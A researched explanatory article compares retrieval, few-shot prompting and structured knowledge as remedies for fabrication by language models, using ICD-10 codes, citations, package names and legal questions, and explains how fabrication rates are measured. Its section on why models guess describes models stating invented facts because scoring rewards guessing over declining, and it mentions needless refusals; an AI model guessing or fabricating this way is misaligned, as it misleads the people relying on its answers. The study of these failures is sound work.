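# Comparing retrieval, few-shot examples and structured knowledge as ways to reduce fabrication by language models

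## What fabrication is and three ways to reduce it

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). Parametric knowledge is what the trained model can recall without being given reference text. It is named after the parameters, or weights, that training adjusts.

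No step in this loop looks anything up. The model produces a journal reference or a medical code token by token, as it does any other text, so the result can be perfectly formatted yet refer to nothing real. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) points out that older classification software cannot make this error because it selects from a fixed set of codes. Fabrication is output that presents as fact something that does not exist or that the model had no basis for. Researchers mostly use a broader term, hallucination, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines as a plausible falsehood. That definition also includes simple mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

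### Four answers to one question

Medical coding is a good running example because an official list determines which codes exist. Hospitals and clinics in the United States record diagnoses using a national classification, ICD-10-CM. CMS and NCHS, the two federal agencies that publish the classification, set the rules for its use in *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), and federal law requires coders to follow them. The list has more than 74,000 codes of three to seven characters, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM*. The edition that took effect on October 1, 2026 added 190 codes and dropped 30, according to *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists.

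One of the new codes is C78.31, for cancer that has spread to the larynx. If a hospital asks a model for that condition's code, four things can happen.

| Outcome | Output | Against the current list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right code | C78.31 | Listed, and fits the patient |
| Real but wrong code | C78.32 | Listed, but means spread to the pharynx |
| Invented code | C78.37 | Not listed |
| Declining | "I don't know the code" | Nothing to check |

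The invented code is clearly fabrication, and anybody with the current list can catch it. C78.32 is harder to classify. The model may have misread the patient's record, which is an ordinary mistake, or it may have had no basis for an answer and produced a code that happens to exist, which is also fabrication. The output looks the same in both cases. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025), a paper from a health software company, separates codes that are not in the code book (Type I errors) from valid codes that are wrong for the patient (Type II errors), and guarantees zero errors only for Type I. The same split appears outside medicine. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, records two of Claude Sonnet 4's suggestions for what the letters PGGB stand for. "Pacific Gas and Electric Company" is a real firm with other initials, and "Post Graduate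 Guidance Bureau" does not exist.

Declining has a cost as well, since a person then has to find the code, but it leaves no false entry in the record.

A model that finished its training before the new edition came out probably doesn't have C78.31 in its parametric knowledge. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that sorts hallucinations by cause, separates missing knowledge of this kind from stored knowledge that is wrong or out of date. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because supplied text has to fill a gap when knowledge is missing and override a stored answer when it is wrong or outdated.

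Models have also had trouble noticing that a code is false. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, made fake codes by changing the final digit of real ones, much as C78.37 differs from C78.31, and asked models to label them as if they were genuine. According to a later benchmark, *Large language models as medical code selectors*, the models understood codes too poorly to tell fake ones from valid ones. Those were early models, and newer ones may do better.

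### Why a model guesses instead of declining

Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing both push models towards guessing. Their argument starts with pretraining, where the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns, so a model trained on enough text gets them right, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow a pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares predicting such facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph.

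To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues set up an imaginary sorting task. Half the items are valid statements, half are plausible errors picked at random, and a classifier has to say which is which. Any language model can serve as the classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, they prove that

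err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in what the model generates, and err_sort is the share of items it sorts wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many wrong answers for each right one, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. When both terms are small, the model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error rate.

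For facts with no pattern, the error rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The last digit of C78.31 has almost no pattern either, but a model can learn from many examples that tumour codes run from C00 to D49. Its guesses will therefore tend to be right at the front of the code and arbitrary at the end, which is probably why invented codes look so credible.

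Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think that the tests developers use to rank models discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If the model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

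OpenAI's figures for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, with nearly three times as many wrong answers. (The newer one was still wrong on more than half of the questions that it did answer.)

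Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model has a one in ten chance of guessing the last digit of the code correctly, a guess would score 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points on average, so the model should decline to answer.

The bound in this argument is a theorem about models that have only been pretrained. It assumes error-free training text, so real text should only make the problem worse. The claim about scoring, by contrast, is an inference from incentives. The 2025 paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced fabrication, and OpenAI's two models surely differ in more than their willingness to guess. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

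Two rival explanations appear beside this one in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). One is that post-training on human ratings causes fabrication, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. The other is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that falsehood is avoidable, since a database that answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The two results are compatible because a system that declines to answer fails Xu's standard of matching the truth but does not state a falsehood.

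Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing convincing, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards an answer.

### How much of it reaches print

Citations are an unusually clear measure of how much fabrication ends up in finished work, because a cited paper either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, four large collections of research papers. References to non-existent works rose sharply from mid-2024, and the team estimates that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. These are a small share of all citations, and the rate stayed between 0.11% and 0.24% across the broad middle range of biomedical journals. But review does not remove many of them. When the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints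 with unmatched references to their journal versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

The 146,932 is a statistical estimate based on a comparison with the years before language models came into wide use. Software that extracts references from PDF files garbles some of them, and a garbled reference looks just like an invented one. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, withdrew the same team's earlier figure of 17% after finding errors of this sort. Garbling also happened before language models, so a comparison with earlier years should cancel much of it.

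A separate audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues also found an increase. One in every 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained a non-existent reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, as Retraction Watch reported in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Their total of over 4,000 non-existent references is far lower, but they covered only biomedical papers and, according to the comparison in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers.

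Both audits check for cited works that do not exist. A citation can also point to a real paper that does not support the claim, which is the equivalent of C78.32. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than citing nonexistent works.

### What each remedy gives the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval for short) supplies the model with facts. Before the model answers, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt, the text that the model continues. For the larynx question, the prompt would hold the patient's note and a few lines from the current code book, including C78.31 with its description, C78.32 for the pharynx and C79.83 for the oral cavity. Born and colleagues offered their models five such candidates for each phrase. The model then has to pick the right line instead of recalling the code, which works only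 if the search has found that line. If the search returns only codes for cancers that began in the larynx, the model can only choose a wrong code, rely on its memory or decline, and models seldom decline. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models chose codes with search results in the prompt. Most of them almost stopped inventing codes, but the models rarely returned no code, and in some cases a model coded an unintelligible entry. The researchers suspect that the search results prevented invented codes, though they did not test this.

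Few-shot prompting shows a model the desired behaviour and format by putting a few worked examples of the task before the real question. Here the examples might be a note about spread to the pharynx with the answer C78.32, a note about spread to the oral cavity with the answer C79.83, and an illegible note with the answer "no code". From these a model can infer that the answer should be a bare code and that it may decline, but they don't include the code for the larynx. A model could even extend the pattern from C78.32 to a neighbouring number, which would be right only by luck. Wu and colleagues varied the number of examples for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and saw little change where knowledge was missing. The hallucination rate went from 13.28% with no examples (zero-shot) to 11.79% with three. They conclude that extra examples mainly help with format.

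Structured knowledge limits or checks what the model may output. It can be a schema (a template that fixes fields and formats), a list of valid values, a set of rules, a knowledge graph (a database of things and the links between them) or an ontology (a formal list of a domain's concepts and the relations between them). Some systems put it in the prompt, for instance by including the branch of the classification that covers secondary cancers. Others use constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break a formal rule; after C78.3, the model could add a 1 or a 2 but not a 7. Still others use a validator, a program that compares the finished code with the list and rejects C78.37. The validator adds nothing to the model's input unless the software asks for a second try.

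A list of valid codes does not prevent the wrong answer C78.32, because that code is on the list. Constrained decoding may make errors harder to spot, because a model that has no basis for an answer and can neither invent a code nor decline will output a real one. The list also has to be current, since a check against last year's edition would reject the right answer, C78.31.

Real systems mix these methods. For example, a system that retrieves five codes and accepts only those five combines retrieval with a constraint. A worked example that happens to contain the answer serves the same purpose as a retrieved document. A claim that retrieval beats examples, or the reverse, therefore means little unless the reader knows what the model received, what it could already recall, and whether it was allowed to decline to answer.

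## How to count fabricated answers

Two studies can report very different fabrication rates for the same model without either being wrong, because they may count different things as fabricated or divide the same count by different totals. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) lists published rates for invented references that range from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked for references. Some of those studies marked each reference as real or invented. Others scored each reference field by field, checking from three fields to more than seven. Rates measured in such different ways can't be used to rank one team's remedy against another's.

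### Checking against a registry

A program can do most of the counting when the answer is a code, a citation or the name of a software package, because it can check whether the item is on a list. Package names are well studied. Programmers download packages from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), and models that write code sometimes include packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and upload malicious code under it, so security researchers have good reason to count these names carefully.

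The checks still make errors, which tend to inflate the fabrication rate. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier evaluations counted Python's built-in modules, such as os and math, as fabricated. These modules come with the language, so they appear in no registry. Counting them raised the reported rates by up to 7.6 percentage points under default settings.

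Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 for invented package names. The first three versions of the paper compared the names with a fixed list from 2025. The fourth checked them against the live registries, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and every model's fabrication rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import statements for packages registered under another name. For example, a Python program that imports cv2 is using a package called opencv-python. Another 51 were for packages that already existed when the model named them.

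A list can also be too new. If a model invents a name and somebody registers it in October, a check in November will count the name as real. Churilov therefore checks whether each name existed when the model produced it. New medical codes such as C78.31 need the same check.

A faulty check can badly miscount fabricated citations. The corrected audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, where the first audit had reported 17%. None of the 939 references that the first audit flagged was fabricated, and it missed all 13 that were. The corrected audit separates "not found", where every lookup finished and nothing matched, from "not checked", where a lookup failed. Without that distinction, a server outage can make real references look fabricated. Even a working lookup can miss a fabrication, since two of the 13 references gave a real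 paper's correct arXiv number but altered its title and authors.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, counts a reference as fabricated only if it contains verifiably false information and repeated manual searches find no matching publication. A missing author or venue is not enough. This deliberately narrow rule probably undercounts fabrications, but few of the references it counts will be false alarms.

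### When a judge has to decide

No registry can settle whether a contract "requires 30 days' notice". Somebody has to compare the statement with the documents, and because people are slow and expensive, researchers often give the job to another language model. This judge can make two kinds of error: it can pass a fabricated answer or flag a sound one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what these errors do to a measured rate. Their formulas are about correct answers, but they carry over directly to fabricated ones. Let φ be the true share of fabricated answers, s the share of fabricated answers that the judge catches (its sensitivity), and c the share of sound answers that it passes (its specificity). On average,

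measured rate = s · φ + (1 − c) · (1 − φ)

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that misses 30% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, so s = 0.7 and c = 0.9. If retrieval cut the true fabrication rate from 20% to 5%, the rate measured with this judge would fall from 22% to 13%. Retrieval would have removed three quarters of the fabrications, but the measured rate would have fallen by only about two fifths. When fabrication is rare, nearly all the answers are sound, and false alarms among them outnumber the real cases. Above a true rate of 25%, the measured rate would be too low.

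Anyone who knows s and c can reverse the calculation:

φ = (measured rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the 13% above, this gives 0.03 / 0.6 = 5%, as it should. To estimate s and c, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 100 fabricated and 100 sound answers in the sample, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points on either side of the corrected 5%, which is too wide to distinguish 5% from zero, however many answers the judge grades afterwards.

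The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in every arm of the experiment. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers not to share one labelled sample across models without justifying it, and warns that when models score close together, even modest leftover bias can make the worse one appear better. The same could happen when comparing remedies if, for instance, the judge is more lenient with an answer that quotes a retrieved passage than with a bare statement.

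### What to divide by

The same set of fabrications can give different rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose a test has N questions. The model answers A of them, and F of those answers contain at least one fabrication. The answers contain C claims, of which f are fabricated. If the output is a list of items such as codes, let D be the number of distinct items and d the number of distinct fabricated items.

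| Rate | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per question | F / N | How often a question leads to a fabrication |
| Per answer given | F / A | How far to trust an answer once there is one |
| Per claim | f / C | How dense fabrication is within the text |
| Per distinct item | d / D | How much of the model's vocabulary of items is invented |

The answer rate is A / N. In the first two rows, the rate per question equals the rate per answer given multiplied by the answer rate.

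When items repeat, the choice between counting occurrences and counting distinct items can more than double the measured fabrication rate. Suppose a model produces 100 codes, of which ten are invalid and all different, while the 90 valid ones include only 30 distinct codes. The rate is 10 / 100, or 10%, by occurrence and 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%, by distinct code. If the ten invalid codes were all the same, the rate by occurrence would still be 10%, but the rate by distinct code would be 1 / 31, or about 3%.

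A hospital that wants to know how many of its records will contain a false code needs the rate by occurrence, which counts repeats. For package names, the number of different invented names also matters, because an attacker might register any of them. In Churilov's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times, using 605 different names. The five models tested had 104 invented names in common.

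Djire and colleagues report the rate of invented packages in two ways. The pooled rate is the number of invented packages divided by the number of all packages, and the per-prompt rate is the invented share for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. If one prompt yields a single package, which is invented, and another yields nine real ones, the pooled rate is 10% and the per-prompt rate is 50%. The pooled rate gives more weight to prompts that produce long lists.

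### Answers and claims in a legal study

Length has a similar effect on free text, because a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared eight retrieval systems on 317 legal questions: 149 in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Each system paired one of four models with one of two search methods: BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, or E5, which ranks them by similarity of meaning. The evaluation split each answer into single factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it.

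For BM25 with GPT-4, 46 of the 149 GDPR answers contained at least one such claim. That is 30.9% (the paper's text has 30.8%), yet the claim-level rate was only 2.9%. Most of the gap is arithmetic. The answers had 13.5 claims on average. If each claim goes wrong independently with probability p, an answer with n claims contains at least one bad claim with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.029 and n = 13.5, this comes to about 33%, close to what Das and colleagues observed. Of the 46 answers with bad claims, 32 had just one.

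Answer-level rates therefore favour systems that write less. On the GDPR questions, BM25 with GPT-5 and E5 with Mixtral-8x7B have similar answer-level rates, 20.1% and 21.5%, but their claim-level rates are 1.5% and 4.7%. GPT-5 wrote three times as many claims per answer, which gave each answer more chances to include a fabricated one. This matters when comparing remedies, because a remedy can change answer length. With each of the four models, answers based on E5's search results contained fewer claims than those based on BM25's. A lawyer who would have to withdraw a filing over one false statement should use the answer-level rate. The claim-level rate is more useful to an editor who will check every statement anyway and needs to plan the work.

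Across systems, the answer-level rate ranged from 8.3% (BM25 with GPT-5, on the civil code) to 48.3% (E5 with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, on the GDPR). Neither search method was consistently better. On the GDPR questions, replacing BM25 with E5 lowered GPT-4's rate from 30.9% to 20.1% but raised GPT-5's from 20.1% to 36.2%.

The 8.3% rate is less reliable than it appears. A legal expert wrote 142 new questions as a check, and the same system's rate was 33.8% on the half about the civil code. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. The broader rate includes these claims, so it should be at least as high, but this system's stricter rate on the original civil code questions is 16.6%, twice the broader rate of 8.3%. The two rates presumably come from different labelling procedures. Experts validated the questions and reference answers but did not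 review the hallucination labels, so labelling errors could explain some of the smaller differences between systems.

### Probes about things that don't exist

Fabrication is hard to detect with ordinary questions, because a system can answer wrongly by misreading a document or correctly from memory. A probe is a question that the supplied documents cannot answer, so a system that is supposed to rely on them should decline.

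Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes RIKER, a method that makes probes by starting from facts instead of documents. A program fills a database with imaginary people, properties and companies, then uses templates, not a language model, to write leases, sales reports and staff evaluations that agree with it. The program also produces an answer key from the database, so no judge is needed. Some probes ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents but has a plausible name from the same pool. Others ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. A model can't have learned about this imaginary world in training, so any specific answer to these probes is a fabrication.

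Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 open-weight models (ones anyone can download), using 172 billion tokens in all. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The documents went straight into the prompt, so there was no search step that could fail and affect the results.

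With about 32,000 tokens of context, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the probes. Other leading models had rates of 5–7%, and the median model's rate was about 25%. Only 11 models were run at 200,000 tokens, and all of them fabricated answers to more than 10% of the probes. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B had the lowest rate at that length, 10.25%, while GLM 4.6 rose from 7.04% at the shorter length to 69.53%. These results are a reason for caution about putting as many documents as possible into the prompt.

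The denominator is the number of probes. The share of fabricated answers in everyday use also depends on how often people ask about things that the documents don't cover, so a rate of 25% does not mean that a quarter of everyday answers would be fabricated. Each figure comes from the temperature and hardware that gave that model its lowest fabrication rate, so the figures show each model at its best. Roig ran the tests at the end of 2025, in English only, and did not include closed models such as Claude or GPT. Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI, made none of the models, but Roig also designed the test, and nobody has yet replicated the results with another evaluation method.

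The most useful finding for choosing a remedy is that reading documents well and resisting fabrication are separate abilities. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at extracting facts that were in the documents, with 91.47% and 90.18% correct, but on the probes GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.37% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.50%. The two would score about the same on a test with only answerable questions. Better documents would help both models with those questions, but there is no reason to expect this to stop Llama from answering when the documents don't contain the answer.

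A test also needs plenty of probes. In the 2025 study, only about 11 of the 110 questions in the 32,000-token set were probes, and Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B fabricated answers to 40.9% of those probes. With a larger question set in 2026, its rate at the same length was 7.04%. Roig had already suspected that the first figure came from having too few probes. Eight runs did not help, because repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers it, not how the model would handle other questions. Even with 150 probes in each set, one large model's rate ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% across four sets of questions about the same documents.

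### Probes with the answer missing from the documents

The other way to build a probe is to take a real question and make sure the collection doesn't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls such questions canaries and uses them to compare three commercial retrieval products. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

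The team took 1,000 short factual questions from a public benchmark, SimpleQA-Verified, and collected one web document for each. All three products searched the same 1,000 documents. A check then showed that 18 of the documents did not contain the expected answer. These gaps were accidental, but the team left them in place and used the 18 questions as canaries. The team asked each product every question three times, which made 54 canary trials per product.

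| Product | Canaries answered | Correct when it answered | Declined, all questions | Correct, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 22.2% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini | 98.1% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 96.8% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 16.7% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 86.6% |

The products had nearly the same accuracy when they answered, but they differed widely in how often they answered when the documents gave no support. Gemini's product answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, yet a ranking by overall accuracy would put it first.

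An answered canary is not always a fabrication. These were real questions about the public world, and Gemini's product got 33 of the 53 right, evidently from parametric knowledge. It gave wrong answers in 20 of 54 trials, or 37%, against six for OpenAI's product and three for CustomGPT.ai's. The canary rate measures whether a product keeps to its documents. To measure fabrication alone, a test needs questions that a model can't answer from memory, as in RIKER. Although do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines would fabricate on private documents, where it can't get the right answer from memory, they did not test this.

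The results need some care because of the commercial interest. CustomGPT.ai's product answered the fewest canaries, three of 18, but OpenAI's answered four, which is no real difference. The gap between CustomGPT.ai's product and Gemini's is far too large to be chance. The OpenAI and Gemini products received a prompt telling them to rely on the documents and how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's never received the part about declining, which should have worked against the company's own product. The three products also ran on different models, with Gemini's using a lighter "Flash" version, so the study doesn't show whether the model, the search or the vendor's settings made the difference.

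The grading itself illustrates judge error. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, graded each answer without knowing which product had written it, and they agreed unanimously 98.9% of the time. Each judge shared a model family with one of the products. When a usage limit left 815 answers with only two judges, a tie-break decided 12 of them. The missing third votes later reversed all 12 decisions, 10 of them in favour of CustomGPT.ai's product. The disagreements were few, but most of the reversed decisions had gone against one product, and more test questions would not have cancelled out that bias.

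### Reporting the answer rate

A model that declines every question has a fabrication rate of zero per question but is useless. Declining only some questions can also lower a model's rate enough to change its ranking. Churilov gave five models the same set of nearly 40,000 programming prompts and recorded how often each one refused or returned no usable code. The last column below is the fabrication rate per prompt divided by the share of prompts answered.

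| Model | Refused | Invented, per package mention | Prompts leading to an invention | Answers containing an invention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

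GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest fabrication rate per prompt, the highest per package mention and a middling one per answer given. Its rate per prompt is low largely because it refused almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected the refusals. Dividing by answers given isn't entirely fair either, because a model that declines the hardest questions is left with an easier set than its rivals.

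The same problem arises when one model is tested with different remedies. Worked examples that include "no code" as an answer may lower the fabrication rate only because the model declines more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on which questions it declined, so it helps to report the answer rate separately for questions the documents can answer and questions they can't. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most of the canaries, as it should have, but also declined about one in ten of the questions whose answers were in the collection. Penalty scoring of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose combines both effects in a single number.

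The answer rate can miss cases where a model still responds but offers less. Djire and colleagues noticed that a defence against invented package names could lower the fabrication rate simply by making the model recommend fewer packages. Their per-prompt average counts an empty list as zero fabrication. They therefore added a usefulness score, based on how many of the recommended packages suit the task and how many of the suitable packages the model found. An empty list gets the lowest possible usefulness score, zero.

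## Setting up retrieval and finding where it fails

When a retrieval system fabricates an answer, the developer needs to know which part to repair. The search may have missed the right passage, or the model may have made something up even though the passage was in the prompt. A count of fabrications doesn't distinguish these cases, and better search helps only in the first.

Retrieval can help a great deal when the documents contain the answers. In tests by do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without any documents gave wrong answers to about 56% of their 1,000 factual questions. The three retrieval products, one of which ran on the same model, were wrong on 2–3%. This is close to a best case for retrieval, because the team had collected one document for each question.

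### The original method

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system has a retriever, which finds passages, and a generator, which writes the answer. The generator is a small language model called BART, and the retriever searches Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

The retriever converts the question x and each passage z into vectors (long lists of numbers), q(x) and d(z). Training pulls the vector of a question towards the vectors of passages that answer it. A passage's score is exp(d(z) · q(x)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Rescaling the scores so that they add up to one gives each passage a weight, p_η(z|x). The probability of an answer y is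 then

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p_η(z|x) · p_θ(y|x, z), summed over the k passages

Here p_θ(y|x, z) is the probability that the generator writes y when its input is the question and passage z. The formula multiplies this probability by the passage's weight and adds up the results for all the passages. Suppose the search for the larynx code returns two passages, the code book's line for C78.31 with weight 0.7 and a paragraph about throat cancer with weight 0.3. If the generator writes C78.31 with probability 0.9 from the first and 0.1 from the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

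Lewis and colleagues call this version RAG-Sequence. A second version, RAG-Token, computes the sum separately for each token yᵢ and multiplies the results, so different parts of an answer can draw on different passages:

p(y|x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ p_η(z|x) · p_θ(yᵢ|x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG-Sequence got 44.5% right using BART, a generator with 400 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters that relied on memory got 36.6%. RAG-Sequence's generator still used its own memory, since it was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

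Most current systems skip the sum and put all k passages into one prompt, from which the model generates its answer. A low-weight passage has little effect on the answer in the formula, but a shared prompt has no such weights, so the model has to determine which passages matter.

### From documents to prompt

Splitting the documents into chunks, the first step, can destroy answers. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this loss on 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. With chunks of 80 tokens, 23 questions lost their answers, compared with three at 140 tokens. Some answers had ended up in short leftover chunks, which the program discarded. No search can recover text that isn't in the index, so checking the chunks for each test answer should come before running any searches. A code book needs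 a further check, because a bad split can separate a code from the heading that marks it as a secondary cancer.

Chunking also affects how often a model declines to answer. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) describes a system that picks a splitting method to suit the documents. With the same search settings and the same model, GPT-4.1, the system answered 65 of 99 questions, compared with 49 for each of two simpler splitting methods. The share of answers that were correct did not fall. Someone comparing fabrication rates per question could easily mistake this kind of change for a change in the model's caution.

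Elaborate splitting is not always worth the extra work, though. In *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), plain fixed-size chunks took the fewest resources to make and were competitive with more complex methods. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit from overlapping neighbouring chunks, a common precaution. Splitting at sentence boundaries worked as well as splitting by meaning for contexts of up to about 5,000 tokens.

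Next, a program indexes the chunks so that it can rank them against a question. A keyword index such as BM25 is good at finding an exact code but can miss "voice box" when the code book has "larynx". An embedding index compares vectors, as Lewis and colleagues did, and can match the two phrases but may blur near-identical entries such as C78.31 and C78.32. Neither was consistently better in the legal study by Das and colleagues. (The collection can also be an ontology or a knowledge graph, in which case the search returns concepts and links.)

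Embedding search also has a mathematical limit, because the length of the vectors restricts how many different combinations of documents it can return as top results. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) tests this with LIMIT, a set of simple questions of the form "who likes X". The test is hard for leading embedding models even in a small version with 46 documents. Training a model on similar questions helped little, so unfamiliar subject matter is probably not the cause.

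To detect a ranking failure, a tester needs to know which passage answers each question. The usual measure is Hit@k, the share of questions for which the right source is among the top k results. Muthyam counts a hit only if the chunk comes from the right paragraph, because a short answer such as "South" or "5,000" can appear in many unrelated paragraphs.

Raising k increases Hit@k but also puts more irrelevant text in the prompt. Muthyam's averages show both effects. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one on a scale from 0 to 1.

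| Passages (k) | Right source found | Answer text in the prompt | F1 | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

The search kept improving as more passages were retrieved, but the answers were best with three. This is surely due in part to the generator, FLAN-T5-base, an old and small model with a limit of 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so it may even have been cut off when the prompt ran over the limit. The problem persists with current models, although they can read far more. Bennani saw quality fall beyond about 2,500 tokens of context with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and in Roig's tests fabrication rose with longer contexts. Finding the best k therefore requires trying several values on the actual model and documents.

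The second and third columns differ because the right source can rank highly without the answer reaching the prompt. The retrieved chunk may come from the right paragraph but not include the answer, or the program may leave the chunk out when the prompt runs out of room. Saving the final prompt for every test question makes this easy to check.

Many systems add a reranker, a second program that reorders the search results before the system drops the lowest-ranked ones. Muthyam's reranker made little difference, probably because it used nearly the same similarity measure as the original search.

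### From prompt to answer

The prompt has to tell the model how to use the passages and what to do if they don't contain the answer. Muthyam's prompt told the model to answer briefly from the context alone, or to output NOT_FOUND. Without such an instruction, a tester can't fairly count an answer from memory against the model.

At the last step, the model can fail by answering without support or by declining when the answer is in the prompt. In pilot runs by do Rosario and colleagues of their own company's product, a third of the failures were needless refusals.

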